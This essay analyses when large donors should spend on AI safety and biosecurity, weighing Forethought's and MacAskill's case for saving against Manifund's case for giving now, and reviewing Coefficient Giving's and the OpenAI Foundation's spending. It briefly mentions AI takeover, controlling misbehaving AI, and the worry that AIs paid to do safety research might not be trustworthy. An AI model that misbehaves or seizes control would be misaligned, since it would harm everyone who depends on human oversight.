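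Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because slower change makes it less likely that a few people seize power. It also estimates that such a future would be 55–90% more valuable with a date of 2035 than with 2045, when authoritarian governments might have more influence. Effort aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as effort aimed at 2035 to do the same good.

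Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can manage that, since they can start work immediately. But donors would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because new organisations have to find and train staff. By 2035 those organisations will have had time to grow, and donors may also be able to pay for AI researchers.

The note is tentative, and its estimates depend on political judgements that people can reasonably disagree about. It also doesn't account for how likely each date is. If a donor's money would do 1.5 times as much good with a date of 2035, but the donor thinks 2027 is twice as likely, planning for 2027 does more good on average.

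Even a donor who plans for 2035 should spend some money now. As Forethought points out, some of the work that matters most on longer timelines, such as teaching students or supporting politicians early in their careers, takes years to produce results.

### The dispute over saving for the intelligence explosion

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI drives very rapid progress. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast about research in progress, he argues that a donor who takes AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects, replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, MacAskill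 suggested in a draft that large donors spend about 5% of their current budget by the end of 2029, whereas Manifund would spend 30–50%.

For a donor with $1bn, the difference between spending 5% and spending 50% is $450m. If investments grow tenfold, the donor has to decide whether $450m now would do more good than $4.5bn during the intelligence explosion. If AI shares halve instead, the choice is between $450m now and $225m later.

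#### Other donors' money

Manifund agrees that returns could be very high, but points out that other donors who expect rapid AI progress own the same shares. It uses a simple model in which a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. Someone who gives $1bn this year might provide half the total. If they instead wait until the $1bn grows to $10bn, the $100bn a year that Manifund expects from other donors will have grown to $1tn, and their $10bn will be about 1% of the total.

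By that measure, giving now does fifty times as much good. But $100bn a year looks high, since Berger's estimate of AI donors' wealth implies only $4–40bn a year, depending on how fast they give it away. Manifund's model also assumes that extra funding quickly becomes less useful, with each doubling of the total adding roughly the same amount of good. The table compares this with the milder assumption that quadrupling total funding doubles the good it does.

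| Other donors' yearly giving, before it grows tenfold | Good done by waiting, if impact is proportional to share | Good done by waiting, if quadrupling funding doubles the good |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| $5bn | 0.33 | 1.6 |

The value of giving now is set at 1, and the value of waiting exceeds that in only one case out of four. Manifund's objection is strong, but it depends on how much other people give, which nobody knows yet.

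#### Paying AI instead of people

MacAskill's second argument is that donors will be able to buy much more during the intelligence explosion. Organisations find it hard to grow today because they have to hire people. If AI can fully replace human researchers, a donor could pay for thousands of them at once to work on pandemic defences, computer security or understanding how AI systems work. Donors who move fast would also find bargains where institutions adapt slowly.

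This could raise g far above 1. If AI cut the cost of a research project by 95%, each dollar would buy twenty times as much work. Even with a 50% chance that the work came in time to matter, waiting would do ten times as much good before counting any investment return.

Manifund replies that humans may have lost their influence by then, and that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve the problem of controlling AI sounds like letting it take over. This argument is most convincing for AI safety research, and less so for work that people can check, such as finding flaws in software. Donors can't safely hand safety research to AIs without good reason to trust them, which today's research is partly meant to provide. Every other donor could also fund the cheaper research, so the best projects might not stay unfunded for long.

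The two sides may also have different goals. Forethought's January note found that efforts to improve the future, assuming AI doesn't take over, probably do the most good if AI research takes more than ten years to automate. Donors with that goal have less reason to hurry than donors who mainly want to prevent a takeover.

#### How long organisations take to grow

Manifund's other main argument is that money can't replace time. A new organisation has to decide what to do, find out whether anyone needs its work and earn people's trust. Donors also need practice, and they can only evaluate past grants if they have made some. A donor who saves everything until 2029 may then find few organisations able to use large sums.

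MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money before the intelligence explosion is often to spend it on things that will let donors give more, and more effectively, when it comes. According to Forethought's summary of the podcast, he also worries that the case for waiting might fail if philanthropy can grow only through real-world experience that no amount of AI thinking can speed up.

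Manifund thinks most ordinary grants already help organisations grow, so the two kinds of spending are hard to separate. This seems true of a grant to a young research group but not of a one-off advertising campaign. A donor who isn't sure whether organisations can grow quickly later could treat early grants as the first stage of a larger project, paying $10m now to find out whether a group could use $100m well in 2029. The early grant is then worth making even if the donor should save most of the money for later.

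#### What donors can fund today

MacAskill still favours some giving now. He thinks today's good opportunities could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund considers this far too low and cites the $20bn it expects campaigns and their supporters to spend on the 2026 American elections. But that figure shows only that politics can absorb a lot of money, and the last dollar may achieve little in such a crowded field. Manifund also suggests, half-jokingly, giving $100m to its own grant programme, in which it has an interest.

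Coefficient Giving's experience is better evidence. It expects to commit over $1bn to AI safety and related work in 2026, and it says it still turns down good proposals so that it can concentrate on the most important ones. This suggests that MacAskill's figure is too low, though it doesn't prove the money will be well spent.

According to Forethought's summary, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A person with $50,000 can give it all to the best project they know of without filling its funding gap, whereas someone with $10bn would soon have to fund worse projects. Small donors may also find it harder to invest in the specialised funds with the highest returns.

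Saving also carries a risk that donors change their minds. Someone who plans in 2026 to give away a fortune in 2032 may by then prefer to keep it. MacAskill and Tom Davidson, a colleague at Forethought, discuss handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. This lowers h, but it commits the donor to a purpose chosen before the intelligence explosion, even though waiting was supposed to let them choose better.

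The evidence seems to favor Manifund's position for work that needs years to mature, and MacAskill's for work that AI will soon do cheaply and that people can check. A large donor can fund the first kind of work now and save for the second. The exact split depends mostly on investment returns and other donors' plans, which are both hard to predict.

### What the funders are doing

Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments for the last three years.

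| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $30m |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m |
| 2026 | On track for over $1bn | Over $150m so far |

In August 2026, it committed $352m to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. These are commitments, not payments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, is due to get more than $70m over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68m over three.

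One reason for the increase is that the head of Coefficient Giving's AI work now expects transformative AI sooner. Another, as with global health, is that the funder expects other philanthropists to give more and wants organisations to be ready for the money. It says "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years" because organisations need time to expand.

Whether this justifies giving now depends on what the money could earn. A donor who has a 5% chance of losing the money each year and expects a 5% annual return should give now if a dollar will do any less good in two years. At the same risk, a donor who expects 50% a year should give now only if a dollar will do less than about half as much good by then. Coefficient Giving and MacAskill could therefore agree that organisations need time but disagree about when to spend.

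Coefficient Giving also makes grants faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant officer who investigated it. The funder approved $10m for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Less investigation means noisier estimates. That matters little for an initial grant that the funder can decline to renew, but more for a grant like the $160m it approved for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions. The funder says staff time is now the main limit on its impact, so it could not quickly follow Manifund's advice with a much larger fund unless it hired more people.

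The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has far more money and has spent a much smaller share of it. It held about $167bn at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2bn was OpenAI equity and $26.8bn was rights to more shares. The foundation granted about $41m that year, or 0.025% of its assets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that almost all of the grant money went to local groups, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

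Spending rose sharply in 2026. In March the OpenAI Foundation's chair, Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1bn over the next year, including early payments towards a previous $25bn commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. In December 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that the foundation had approved $1bn of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

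Even so, $1bn is only 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The table shows what each side's position in the 2026 dispute would imply for a fund of that size.

| Plan | Spending by the end of 2029 | Share of $167bn |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn a year from 2026 | $4bn | 2.4% |
| MacAskill's draft, as Manifund reports it | $8.4bn | 5% |
| The $25bn commitment, if paid by then | $25bn | 15% |
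| Manifund | $50–84bn | 30–50% |

If the foundation kept giving $1bn a year, it would spend more slowly than even MacAskill recommends. It has not set a date for spending the $25bn.

The OpenAI Foundation has practical reasons to start slowly. Almost all its wealth is in shares of OpenAI, which are hard to sell because the company is private. They may soon become easier to sell, since OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, according to Inside Philanthropy. In August, the foundation described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles. But holding the shares is a large bet that a cautious donor would want to reduce. If OpenAI's value fell by 15%, the foundation would lose about as much as it has promised to give away.

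The foundation's plans affect g for every other donor. Suppose funders spend $2bn a year on AI safety and there is a 20% chance that the foundation adds $10bn next year. If each doubling of the total does the same amount of good, the extra $10bn would reduce what another dollar achieves by five-sixths. Averaged over both possibilities, g would be about 0.83. With h at 5%, other donors would then need an investment return of about 26% to justify waiting. If the foundation published a spending schedule, other donors could plan with much less guesswork.

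It is also unclear how the foundation chooses which causes to fund. Its three priority programmes are life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Taylor says the initial focus is on Alzheimer's because the disease is difficult and AI can find patterns in complex data. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the resilience programme will start with biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact".

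This is partly a test of timeframe. A near-term risk may deserve money first if the chance to reduce it will soon disappear, but being near-term doesn't by itself show that a dollar spent on it will do more good. Zaremba's reasoning about cybersecurity comes closer to comparing marginal returns. Large companies can already pay to protect themselves, so the foundation plans to concentrate on important organisations that can't.

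The announcements of these programmes don't compare their expected returns. Comparing them would be difficult, since it would mean weighing a better Alzheimer's treatment against a lower chance of an engineered pandemic. But even rough estimates would help show whether the foundation's preference for near-term risks is leading it to pass over better uses of the money.
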